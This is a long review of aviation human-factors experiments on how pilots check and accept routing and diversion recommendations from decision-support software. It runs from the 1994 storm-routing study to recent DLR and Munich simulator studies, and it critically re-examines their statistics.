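Case 3 was set two minutes after take-off on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Scattered thunderstorms lay along the way south, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The pilot could go east or west. With its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms in Texas and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered much better.

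The eastern route was clear of weather only if the forecast was exactly right. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together with the aircraft between them. The computer did not account for this risk because it treated the forecast as certain. Engineers call software brittle when it works well in the situations its designers planned for but fails in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, list several causes, including designers' failure to foresee a situation and their deliberate simplification of the problem to save time or money. A diversion adviser that leaves out traffic is brittle in the same way.

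One of the ten sketching-only pilots took the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received it automatically. In their summary, Smith and colleagues say that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment," but that claim rests on a difference of three pilots. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a two-sided p of about 0.3 for one in ten against four in ten. Combining the two groups that had the computer's help (seven of 20) and comparing them with the sketching-only group still gives about 0.2. The researchers would have needed about 30 to 40 pilots in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 10% and 40%.

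The experiment therefore does not establish that automatic suggestions lead more pilots into bad routes, although the difference was in the direction Layton and colleagues had predicted. The evidence about how the pilots reached their decisions is more useful.

### Checking and accepting anyway

Most of the four pilots who accepted the eastern route did not simply trust the computer without checking. Nine of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, so at least three of those four must have done so. In the sketching-only group, only five explored that much. This comparison probably overstates the difference a little, because the pilots with an automatic suggestion began with one route already drawn and needed only one more to count as explorers.

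One of them, identified as A9, compared the suggested eastern route with the original for time, fuel and turbulence before looking at any weather. He then compared the two routes on the weather and sketched a western alternative. The turbulence forecast for that alternative showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it. That left the computer's route, which he took. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western deviation to the plan he had selected.

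Several pilots in his group reasoned in much the same way. They rejected the western route on a single criterion, then accepted the suggestion because they saw no other plausible option. Psychologists call the first step elimination by aspects, a shortcut Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which people discard an option for failing one test without weighing its other merits. The shortcut can be reasonable when time is short, but A9 and the others were comparing a route that had failed a test with one they had not tested in the way that mattered.

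The pilots' method of checking also favoured the suggested route. The computer had built the eastern route to avoid all forecast turbulence, so a pilot who checked it against the turbulence forecast would find nothing wrong. The route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and checking against the same forecast could not reveal that. A western route that allowed for light turbulence would always look worse on the forecast display.

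Another pilot, C8, was in the group that could request a route. He asked for one with no turbulence and no precipitation and, like A9, received the eastern route. He also sketched a western alternative and found moderate turbulence near its end, but he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He then went back to the weather and spent considerable time studying how it was developing before he chose the western route, knowing he might have to change it later. A9 could perhaps also have flown above the turbulence that led him to drop his western route, since it stopped 4,000 feet below the aircraft's maximum altitude.

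Pilots who sketched their own routes without a suggestion chose the eastern route less often, but some still chose poorly. S6, the sketching-only pilot who took the eastern route, built it one leg at a time, choosing whichever next leg looked clearest, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also looked at the forecast when he should have looked at the current weather, which showed no storms on the first part of the western route. Like A9, he said afterwards that the western route was better. Another sketching-only pilot flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

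### How a suggestion shapes the check

Layton and colleagues object to explaining such results as "overreliance", which they call a "rather shallow" label. The word fits the four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route in Case 3, but it describes the outcome, and a designer cannot learn from it what to change. They argue instead that each version of the software led pilots to look at different things at different moments, and so to ask different questions.

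One example is Case 1, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a wall of storms ahead. All 30 pilots went north. Most of those with the computer's help took its route, which turned back towards the destination soon after passing the storms. Six of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes stayed further north for longer. Sketching a route meant choosing each leg in turn, so at one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn or carry on. They zoomed in to make that choice, saw how close the turn would bring them to the forecast storms, and began to wonder aloud what would happen if the storms moved. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the computer's help looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine.

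Either route was reasonable in Case 1, so the difference did no harm. The same question, what if the forecast is wrong, did matter in Case 3, and pilots who saw a finished route thought about that question less or not at all.

The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee this happening in Case 1. They admit that, like their participants, they had failed to think through what an uncertain forecast would mean in that case.

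This limits what researchers can learn about checking from a computer log. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion looked at the storm radar in Case 3, and nine displayed the jet routes. A researcher who counted only which data they opened and how many routes they drew would conclude that they had verified and explored thoroughly, because the gap in their reasoning appears only in what they said aloud.

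More checking does not necessarily mean less trust. In the automatic group, no pilots explored in Case 1, four did in Case 2, and nine did in each of Cases 3 and 4. The procedure gave them no sign that a suggestion had been bad. Case 3 was harder, with storms spread over a wide area and no route free of problems, and the pilots had also had more practice by then. Because all the pilots did the cases in the same order, the effects of difficulty and practice are impossible to separate.

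Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas, shows that a rejected suggestion may not have been wrong. The computer suggested a northern route, which used about 2% less fuel and took three minutes less than the southern one, but the storm was drifting north-east, towards it. Ten of the 30 pilots accepted the extra fuel and time of the southern route. Seven pilots in the automatic group took a northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, but that difference could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right.

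### Dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who replan routes far more often than captains do and so might be harder to mislead. Drawing on both experiments, Smith and colleagues concluded in 1997 that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how people assess a situation and weigh the alternatives if it comes early in their own thinking. The 1997 paper's abstract adds that a poor suggestion can strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

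This matters when a captain and a dispatcher must both agree to a route change. Suppose each has a 40% chance of accepting a bad route, the rate among the ten pilots in the automatic group. If they judge independently, both accept it 16% of the time. If they see the same suggestion and it leads both to reject the western route because of the same turbulence, both could accept the bad route close to 40% of the time. The second person then adds little protection, even if both check conscientiously.

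Layton and colleagues proposed that crews and dispatchers review each other's suggested routes to catch errors. This should work better if the second person studies the weather before seeing the first person's choice.

### How much a check protects

The 10% threshold in the earlier example of a four-minute check applies only if the check always catches the error. Case 3 gives a rough idea of how often a real check catches one. Of the nine pilots in the automatic group who explored, five or six avoided the eastern route, depending on whether the tenth pilot, who did not explore, was one of the four who took it. If a check catches 56% to 67% of errors, the threshold rises to between 15% and 18%. This is only an illustration, because the sample is tiny, the researchers chose the case to be difficult, and some of those pilots might have refused the route without exploring.

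Case 3 weakens the assumption that a suspicious pilot who cross-checks everything at least gains safety for the time he spends. Such a pilot might look harder at the forecast than A9 did. But if suspicion only makes him draw another route and compare it on the display that the computer used, he spends the time and may still accept the bad suggestion. Smith and colleagues point out that designers usually rely on the person who makes the final decision to catch the errors of brittle software, and Case 3 shows how this safeguard can fail.

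Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route in each general direction, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. In Case 3, the computer would then have shown A9 a good western route from the start, although he might still have rejected it for its turbulence. Layton and colleagues did not conclude that designers should remove the suggestions altogether. Without them, pilots wasted fuel in Case 2, and two sketching-only pilots each made six attempts at a route in Case 3.

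The researchers also suggested a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or a rule that stops the computer from proposing such a route. Either would have dealt with the eastern route directly, but the designer must know in advance that forecasts near storms are unreliable. That is easy to see after Case 3, but it is harder to guard against problems the designer has not anticipated. The researchers also warned that pilots may fixate on the routes they are shown and fail to notice a better one that the computer has missed.

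## Tests of diversion advisers that explain their recommendations

The route planner in the 1994 experiment gave pilots no estimate of how risky its proposals were. Some later advisers give one, and a few also display their reasons. These explanations could reduce the work of checking, either by putting the relevant data beside the recommendation so that each check takes less time, or by making pilots more confident so that they check fewer recommendations. Faster checks need not reduce safety, but pilots who skip checks may accept a bad recommendation.

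### The Emergency Landing Planner

NASA built its Emergency Landing Planner to rank runways for the crews of damaged aircraft. In a 2013 experiment by Meuleau and colleagues, the planner generally helped pilots make faster and better decisions when the weather was very poor, and pilots reported that it reduced their workload. Many still preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind. Those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash in the simulator.

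Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) describe this experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*. They suspected that those pilots would have chosen differently if they had known how risky each option was. The researchers had 12 airline pilots work through six diversions around Denver on PowerPoint slides. For each diversion, the pilots rated the safety of five landing options, listed in random order, and then ranked them from best to worst.

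The most basic version of the slides showed only the weather, the runway and the airport's facilities. Another added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. The fullest version also gave short reasons, for example that the crosswind was too high for a safe landing. An estimate of 34% means that the crew would probably have to break off the approach and try again, not that the aircraft has a 66% chance of crashing. Ho and colleagues made a point of explaining this during training.

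Trust scores rose as the slides explained more, though only the difference between no explanation and the fullest version was clearly significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons. Workload did not change significantly. It was lowest when pilots saw the probability without the reasons, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have relied on the number and looked less closely at everything else. The pilots had no time limit and were not flying an aircraft, so the workload result may not hold in a real emergency.

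In half of the scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger needed a doctor, and the planner had no data about passengers. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| What the planner knew | No explanation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the pilot | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
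| Less than the pilot | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Closer agreement is welcome when the planner has all the facts. When it lacks an important one, pilots should depart from its ranking, but they seem to have done so less when they were shown its reasons. In those scenarios, their rankings also moved further from the average ranking of the whole group. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The rise from 0.16 to 0.42 could be chance, because each figure in the table rests on only about a dozen rankings. Still, it resembles the result for the Cameron University students, who relied more on an aid after hearing why it might err, even when the aid did not deserve that reliance.

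### Six aircraft at once

In a later study, published in 2016, Sadler and colleagues recorded what pilots did as well as what they felt. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, each played a ground operator who had to find landing places for six aircraft under time pressure. Each pilot completed six scenarios, or 36 diversions. The pilots took the aircraft in a prescribed order and decided alone, without talking to a crew or a controller.

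NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which uses the Emergency Landing Planner's algorithm, recommended one runway for each aircraft. In two scenarios, the pilots saw only the recommended runway, its length, the type of approach and the distance. In two others they also saw the probability of landing on the first attempt, and in two more they saw the reasons for that probability as well. In every scenario they could open the airport weather broadcast and the approach charts, or ask the planner about another runway.

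Three aircraft in each scenario were low-risk, meaning that their best runway offered at least an 80% chance of success. The other three were high-risk, with a chance of only 40% to 65% at their best runway. The table gives the share of recommendations that pilots verified by opening the weather broadcast or the charts, and the share after which they explored other airports. The last two rows give the number of pilots who accepted all six recommendations of that kind.

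| Behaviour | Bare recommendation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, low-risk | about 62% | 28–34% | 28–34% |
| Verified, high-risk | 65% | 41–44% | 41–44% |
| Explored, low-risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored, high-risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Accepted all six, low-risk | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Accepted all six, high-risk | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

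Explanation had a statistically significant effect on verification (p = 0.015), and nearly all of the effect came from showing pilots a probability. Adding written reasons made almost no difference to how often pilots verified or explored, though their trust scores were highest when they had the reasons. Whether the reasons seem worth adding therefore depends on whether a designer measures trust or checking.

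Seeing the probability also changed where pilots spent their effort. With bare recommendations, they verified and explored about equally for low-risk and high-risk aircraft, which suggests that they had not worked out which ones were in trouble. Once they could see the probability, they explored about half as often for the low-risk aircraft (p = 0.018) and as often as before for the high-risk ones. That is a sensible way to divide attention when there are six aircraft to land and little time.

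When the planner recommended an airport without giving a probability, pilots looked at other airports about 74% of the time but rejected the recommendation only about 21% of the time. So in at least half of these cases, they looked at alternatives and then accepted the planner's choice.

The time the probability saves depends on how long a check takes, which Sadler and colleagues do not report. With the earlier assumptions of 20 seconds to read a recommendation and 240 seconds to check it, cutting verification from 62% to 31% lowers the average time from about 169 seconds to 94. But pilots in this study counted as verifying even if they only opened the weather broadcast. If that takes 30 seconds, the saving is about nine seconds per aircraft.

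### Why pilots kept looking when the risk was high

Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates but not its claim to have found the best airport. They suggest that pilots lost confidence in the planner's solutions as the risk rose, but a simpler explanation does not require any loss of confidence.

If the recommended airport has a success probability of s, another airport can improve on it by at most 1 − s. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a chance d that the planner has missed a better airport. The most that a search can be expected to gain is then

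d × (1 − s)

With d = 0.1, that is half a percentage point when s = 0.95, which is hardly worth a busy pilot's time, but 4.5 percentage points when s = 0.55. So the same slight doubt about the planner gives the pilot nine times as much reason to search when the recommended landing is risky.

Pilots may cross-check more without having lost trust in the software. Emergencies tend to leave only risky options, so pilots will probably explore more in an emergency than on a routine reroute even if their trust has not changed. A researcher would have to compare emergencies of similar risk, before and after the software made errors, to see whether the errors had increased cross-checking.

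Reasons also did not always persuade pilots to accept recommendations for high-risk aircraft. Only two of the 12 pilots accepted all six high-risk recommendations when they could read the reasons, compared with five who saw recommendations without reasons. A reason such as a strong crosswind gives a pilot something specific to disagree with. However, Sadler and colleagues note that their statistical methods could not properly test whether the effect of explanations depended on the level of risk.

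### Claims that the tests do not support

Two of the findings in Sadler and colleagues' abstract were not statistically significant in their own tests. One is that pilots verified more when the risk was high (49% against 43%). The other, which they repeat in their conclusion, is that pilots agreed with the planner more often as it explained more.

Agreement did vary with risk (p = 0.046). Pilots accepted 79% to 95% of low-risk recommendations, depending on the display, and 73% to 86% of high-risk ones. One passage in the results says agreement rose with risk, but these figures show it fell. Agreement was high throughout, which left little room for an explanation to raise it. With only 12 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

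### Whether it was safe to check less

The planner always recommended the runway its own algorithm ranked best, so a pilot who accepted a recommendation without checking it lost nothing by the planner's measure. The study shows that pilots check less when given a probability, but it did not test whether checking less is safe, because the pilots received no bad recommendations to catch.

As a rough calculation, suppose 5% of a planner's recommendations are bad and a check catches 60% of those, about the rate at which exploring pilots avoided the poor route in the 1994 experiment. If pilots check 62% of recommendations at random, they follow about 31 bad ones in every thousand recommendations. If they check 31%, they follow about 41. The increase would be smaller if the planner rarely erred when it reported a high probability, because the checks pilots skipped would then be the ones least likely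 to catch a bad recommendation.

The probability could also be wrong. A planner using an old weather report might give an airport a 95% chance of success even though the crosswind there has since risen above the limit. A pilot given only the recommendation would probably have opened the weather broadcast and found the newer wind. For low-risk aircraft, the pilots in this study opened the broadcast only about half as often once they saw a reassuring probability, and the results give no evidence that they could have told a wrong probability from a right one. To find out, researchers would have to mix false probabilities with true ones. The scenarios in which Ho and colleagues withheld facts from the planner come closest to such a test, and their results are somewhat worrying.

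The pilots mostly suggested ways to make checks quicker, and their most common request was for fewer menus. They wanted the weather for nearby airports to stay on the screen and the charts for the recommended runway to open automatically. Changes like these would shorten each check without giving pilots a reason to skip it, so they look safer than a display that mainly reassures them.

In his interview, one pilot described how he thought the planner should make decisions, and his description effectively matched the method it already used. He had seen its reasons for a dozen aircraft without recognizing that method.

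### Explanations that pilots forgot to open

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System that monitors the weather, the route and the destination airport and suggests what to do. Ternus (2024) tested it on 18 pilots in a flat-panel simulator of an Airbus cockpit for her master's thesis, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*. Nine pilots used a version with explanatory pages, and the rest used one without them. The pages showed the source of each message, a confidence level, and the values behind each airport's rating.

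Each pilot flew towards Munich twice. On one flight the crosswind there rose above the company's limit, and on the other snow threatened to close both runways. The AI did not exist yet, so Ternus wrote the messages herself with help from two pilots and an engineer.

The explanatory pages made little difference to trust. On a 25-item questionnaire, pilots with the pages averaged 3.37 out of 5 after the first flight and 3.43 after the second, against 3.24 and 3.26 for pilots without them. On one direct question about trust, the two groups had identical averages after each flight. The groups differed significantly on only one trust item. After the second flight, pilots with the pages agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.78 against 2.67). That result is borderline on a two-sided test, and the trust questionnaires contained more than 40 items,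 so the difference may be due to chance.

In interviews, however, the pilots said that the explanations helped them trust the system, especially the source of the data. There are several possible reasons for the mismatch. Nine pilots per group are too few to detect a small effect, and pilots in a laboratory may trust the data from the start. Several pilots also forgot that they could tap a message to open its explanation, so explanations shown this way may not help busy pilots. Two of those who forgot began opening the explanations only on the second flight, after a reminder, and then rated the information as more sufficient.

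Ternus did not measure how long pilots spent checking, but her observations suggest that explanations can prompt checks as well as replace them. Some pilots without the pages wanted to ask air traffic control whether anyone had really reported the turbulence on the screen. Seeing the source might have made that call unnecessary. But the pilots who had the pages used the system more intensively, and seven of the nine wanted even more detail. Seven pilots asked for links to the original sources.

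One pilot expected experience with the system to matter more than anything on the screen. He said three good experiences would make him think highly of the system, but "if you have a bad one twice, you question it all the more."

### When more information means more work

The rerouting assistant HARVIS was meant to support a pilot flying alone by taking over part of a copilot's role in a diversion. Eight professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, *HARVIS*, 2022). The assistant ran on a tablet and predicted flight paths to nearby airports using deep learning, a method that learns patterns from large amounts of data. It listed the airports in order, with their good and bad points in colour.

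The pilots took 4 minutes 37 seconds on average to choose an airport after an engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds after a passenger fell ill. Bejarano and colleagues call these times quite short compared with the traditional process, but no pilots did the same task without the assistant. A separate DLR simulator study found that choosing an airport can take up to 20 minutes, during which an aircraft at a typical cruising speed of 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles. That study used a different and more complex scenario, so the difference in times does not measure the assistant's benefit.

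All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would use it in service. But they complained that it showed too much data, which added to their workload. They understood the information but found it hard to process quickly enough to make the best decision. Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that the display needs more work before it reduces workload.

The pilots missed a copilot who would interpret the data and challenge their reasoning. The assistant gave them facts about each airport but did not argue for one over another, so they still had to do most of the comparison themselves.

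After the engine failure, only one pilot is recorded as choosing the airport at the top of the list. Others flew further for a longer runway, a maintenance hangar or an airport they knew. After the medical emergency, four of the eight flew past closer airports to a big one, where they expected better help for the passenger. Yet the pilots generally said they trusted the assistant. Their choices look more like disagreement about what matters in choosing an airport than distrust. That disagreement is also why the HARVIS researchers want to add airlines' preferred airports to the system.

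Another DLR prototype shows that a comparison meant to help pilots can also add to their work. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, a paper by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz for the 2025 German aerospace congress, describes a test with 14 pilots in online meetings. The pilots had to find an airport in two scenarios. In one, the rudder jammed on a flight between Stockholm and Rome, which limited the crosswind for landing to 15 knots. In the other, the aircraft lost hydraulic fluid between Marseille and Stavanger. The software coloured unsuitable runways red and gave the cause when the user hovered over them.

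Pilots rated most features favourably but found the comparison view the least helpful. It used bars to show how far each airport's distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and spare runway were above or below those of a reference airport. The software scaled the bars to the largest value in each column, so one very distant airport could make the differences between the others look small. Four pilots said this scaling made the bars harder to interpret. Most said the view was complex and took practice, which few pilots would get from real diversions. Paul and colleagues did not measure decision time or checking, and chose failures that allowed plenty of time. The pilots could not operate the software themselves, so the study shows little about how it would work in a cockpit.

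### Looking at more airports

*Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, by Watts, Christmann and colleagues, provides the best data on the effort of checking recommendations in an emergency. It reports a 2012 study at Georgia Tech in which eight airline pilots each faced eight simulated emergencies, from an onboard fire to a stuck rudder. The aid ranked three to six landing sites by total score. Pilots could open a page for each site with its subscores and the data behind them, such as runway length and weather. One expert with more than 20,000 flight hours had set the scores in advance, with unlimited time, so the top site was always the expert's choice.

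The pilots took an average of 110 seconds and chose the top site in 57.8% of runs. In the other 42%, they rejected the advice that was best by the expert's standard. Some of the sites they chose instead may have been nearly as good, since several sites were close in quality in at least one scenario. The fire scenario is more troubling, because only one of the eight pilots chose the expert's site. One pilot said that only the nearest runway matters in a fire, and a pilot who believes that will not read an explanation of why another airport is better.

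Pilots who opened more information pages took much longer to decide (a correlation of 0.74) and reported a higher workload (0.35), but they did not choose significantly better sites (0.17, p = 0.178). Watts and colleagues report this last result, but write in the next sentence that those who looked at more sites "did select significantly better alternatives." They may also have the direction wrong. They scored the best site as 1 and worse ones with higher numbers, so a positive correlation, if it reflected a real effect, would mean that pilots who opened more pages chose worse sites.

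Difficult cases could have caused both the extra checking and the poorer choices, since pilots opened an average of 5.9 pages in emergencies for which they had no training and 3.6 in familiar ones. These results therefore don't prove that looking at more sites is useless, but they count against the assumption that time spent checking reliably leads to a better decision. The 1994 pilots explored thoroughly and still took the route between two storms, which suggests a reason why it might not.

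The researchers were mainly testing a dial that let pilots filter the list by type of landing site. Pilots chose one of the top two sites in 84% of runs with the dial and 66% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither was the dial's effect on decision time or workload. In unfamiliar emergencies, pilots opened an average of 5.3 pages with the dial and 6.5 without it. Removing unsuitable airports before the pilot starts reading may save more effort than explaining why each one is unsuitable.

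Offering a single route saves the most time, but perhaps for the wrong reason. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues (2024) walked six pilots through mock-ups of a rerouting assistant from HAIKU, a European project. The pilots first told the assistant whether to prioritize passenger comfort, airline profit or their own mental workload. One version then offered three routes, another two, and a third offered only one when the threat was minor.

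Pilots decided faster when they saw one route than when they saw several. Hentati and colleagues think pilots may have accepted the single route even when it was not the best for them, because they had little to compare it with. The pilots preferred the version with three routes. The study was small and had no statistical tests, but it shows why a short decision time does not prove that an explanation works, since a pilot can decide quickly either because the reasons are clear or because the display offers nothing else to consider.

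### Building trust before the emergency

*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a DLR assistant that runs on a tablet in the cockpit and starts explaining its recommendations well before any emergency. It evaluates 16 categories of information and always shows the three best airports for a diversion at that moment. During a quiet cruise, pilots can compare these with the airports they would have chosen themselves. In an emergency, they select a medical, technical or land-as-soon-as-possible mode, which changes how the assistant weights the information.

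Several features make checking easier. The ring around each airport is fuller the higher its rating, so the crew can see how far the first choice is ahead of the second. A table lists the most influential factors first, and a comparison mode moves factors that are equal for all three airports to the bottom. Pilots can replace the third airport with one they choose and see why it scored lower. They can also look up the source and age of any data and change the priority of the factors.

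DLR held interface workshops with 18 airline pilots, who disagreed about how much of the screen the map should fill. Niermann and colleagues write that the assistant significantly reduces pilots' cognitive load, but they give no measurements. In a project that began in 2025, DLR is preparing the assistant for the market.

Pilots rarely divert, but daily use still gives them experience with the assistant. Because normal flights land at their planned destination, however, pilots get no real feedback on its diversion advice. They can only see whether the advice matches their own judgment, and Niermann and colleagues expect trust to grow when it does.

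That tempts designers to build advisers that agree with pilots. The assistant gives priority to airports ahead of the aircraft, which makes practical sense because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. But Niermann and colleagues also cite pilots' preference for airports within about 30 degrees of the current heading, while acknowledging that people favour what lies ahead even when the best option is behind them. An adviser is most useful when it contradicts a mistaken preference, as the Emergency Landing Planner did when pilots wanted the longer runway. Pilots who trust an adviser because it usually agrees with them may be least willing to follow it when it disagrees.

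## The Munich study of recommendations and continuous support in diversions

An adviser that runs throughout the flight, like the DLR assistant, might also save time in an emergency, because the pilot would already have looked at nearby airports. Researchers at LMU Munich and fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, tested this idea in a simulator after interviewing pilots about what such a tool should do and what could go wrong with it.

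### The fear of extra work

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), three of them test pilots who had flown fighters. All four could imagine AI helping them, but they worried much more about how it would perform when a flight departed from its plan than about whether they could understand it. One said that flight automation is "a dream" as long as everything goes as planned, but that problems start when the crew has to deviate.

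Researchers call automation clumsy if it saves work when the crew has little to do and adds work when the crew is busy. A diversion adviser would be clumsy if a pilot handling an engine failure also had to dismiss unsuitable proposals or type in facts that the software lacked. Existing instruments mostly avoid this. The hydraulic pressure gauge has a green range, and one pilot explained that he only checks whether the value is in the green, not whether it is 260 or 280 bar. A proposed airport has no such range, so checking it takes more thought.

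Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three pilots mock-ups of a diversion tool. They asked what the pilots would do if the tool had no information about a no-fly zone around the airport it rated best. One replied that pilots must be able to rely on a tool with so much influence on their decisions to recognise such things. Another was asked whether he would worry that the tool had missed information or miscalculated. He said that if he had to use it that way, he would not use it at all, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

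The team then interviewed more pilots for a 2023 study. Its eight participants seem to include these three, since some of the same quotations appear in both papers, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight said they would use such a tool only if they could rely on it, and that they did not want to work out whether it was right while making the decision. One asked, "Do I have to do that every single time?" Yet six of the eight also said they would double-check the tool, and five said they would reach their own decision first.

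The pilot who would rather decide for himself has a reasonable objection if checking a recommendation takes as long as making the decision, as in the earlier calculation. But he had seen only a mock-up, which had never given him a bad recommendation. If he refused to use the finished product, it would be because of the effort he expected, not because errors had reduced his trust.

These pilots wanted a tool that someone else had already shown to be reliable, which is the purpose of certification. Certification can establish how well a tool performs in general, but not whether a particular recommendation leaves out something important. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) accepts that controllers will have to judge an AI agent's actions as they work, but argues that the interface should help them adjust their trust in real time so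 that the burden does not fall entirely on them.

One of the three pilots in the 2022 interviews also saw legal value in a certified tool. If something went wrong, he could show a judge a screenshot of the recommendation he had followed. That would give pilots a reason to follow the tool even when they had doubts about it.

### Backward and forward reasoning

The team warned early on, in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021), that even well-designed explanations might not deal adequately with uncertain output. The main reason, according to *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), is that reviewing a recommendation is a second task on top of the decision itself.

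A pilot who reasons backward starts from the recommended airport and looks through the data for reasons to accept or reject it. Because the pilot did not help produce the recommendation, they must work out the reasons for it themselves. A pilot who reasons forward follows the order FOR-DEC prescribes, starting from the situation, collecting facts and then choosing an airport.

The direction in which a pilot reasons can change the decision. In the earlier example, Hamburg closes and the software recommends Hanover. A pilot working backward from the recommendation checks Hanover's runway, its weather and the fuel on arrival, finds nothing wrong and accepts. If the software has no column for traffic, the pilot never considers it. A pilot working forward starts from Hamburg being closed to everyone, and is more likely to think of the other crews heading for Hanover.

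The team designed continuous support to help pilots reason forward. The tool stays on during normal flight and marks possible problems at surrounding airports without recommending an airport. This suits how pilots already work: they prepare an alternative to the destination before take-off and keep checking during the flight that it is still usable. One pilot in the 2023 interviews disliked leaving the planning until an emergency occurs. If the software later recommends an airport, the pilot can compare it with an existing plan.

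*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on medical emergencies. Participants had often made their first decisions before the AI's recommendations appeared, and said they used the recommendations to check those decisions.

### Four versions of one tool

For the 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues built four versions of a tablet tool and gave each version to eight professional pilots. Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers and two were captains. The four groups' median experience ranged from 2,450 to 2,750 flight hours, so differences in experience probably do not explain the results.

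Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table without AI |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table sorted by score, up to three recommended airports, problems in yellow or red |
| Continuous | Table with problems in yellow or red | The same, adjusted to the type of emergency, with no recommendation |
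| Combined | Table with problems in yellow or red | As in the recommendations version |

The researchers had tuned the scoring formula by hand and used no machine learning, so the experiment tests how pilots handle advice, not how good an AI's advice would be.

Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the tablet beside it, and thought aloud through three scenarios in a fixed order:

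1. An engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva for London. The tool's first choice was Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers expected pilots to agree with this and to gain some initial trust in the tool.
2. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich. The tool's first choice was Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected disagreement.
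3. A power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, on a flight from Sharm El Sheikh. The tool's first choice was Hanover, because it did not consider the traffic there. Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig had slightly worse but workable weather.

The researchers encouraged the pilots to consider everything they would on a real flight, including whom they would call. They also told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

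### Time to a decision

Timing started when the pilot called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode, and stopped when the pilot announced an airport. The table shows the differences that Zhang and colleagues count as significant. They used a threshold of 10% for some comparisons, so two of the four differences would not be significant at the more usual 5%.

| Scenario | Comparison | Seconds saved | 95% interval | p |
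|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations against baseline | 85 | −4 to 174 | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Continuous against baseline | 99 | 10 to 188 | 0.025 |
| Engine failure | Combined against baseline | 119 | 30 to 208 | 0.006 |
| Medical emergency | Combined against recommendations | 82 | −6 to 170 | 0.073 |

After the engine failure, all three AI versions saved time compared with the baseline. The continuous version did so without proposing an airport, so marking the problems in the table was apparently enough.

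In the medical emergency, recommendations alone did not save significant time. Pilots in a great hurry mostly looked at the nearest airport and checked for reasons not to use it, which is quick even without AI. Those who saw a recommendation without having prepared for it still had to verify it. Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca during the cruise in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight then treated the recommendation as confirmation of their choice.

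The 82 seconds are a rough estimate of the time it takes to verify a recommendation that comes without preparation. An airliner at 450 knots covers about ten nautical miles in that time. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, so choosing the right airport mattered more here than choosing it 82 seconds sooner.

The measured decision times excluded the time pilots spent with the tool before the emergency, so the combined version may have moved work into the cruise instead of removing it. That would still be useful, because pilots can easily spare a minute in the cruise. A later summary, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), says that only the combination led to faster decisions, but in the engine failure every AI version was faster than the baseline.

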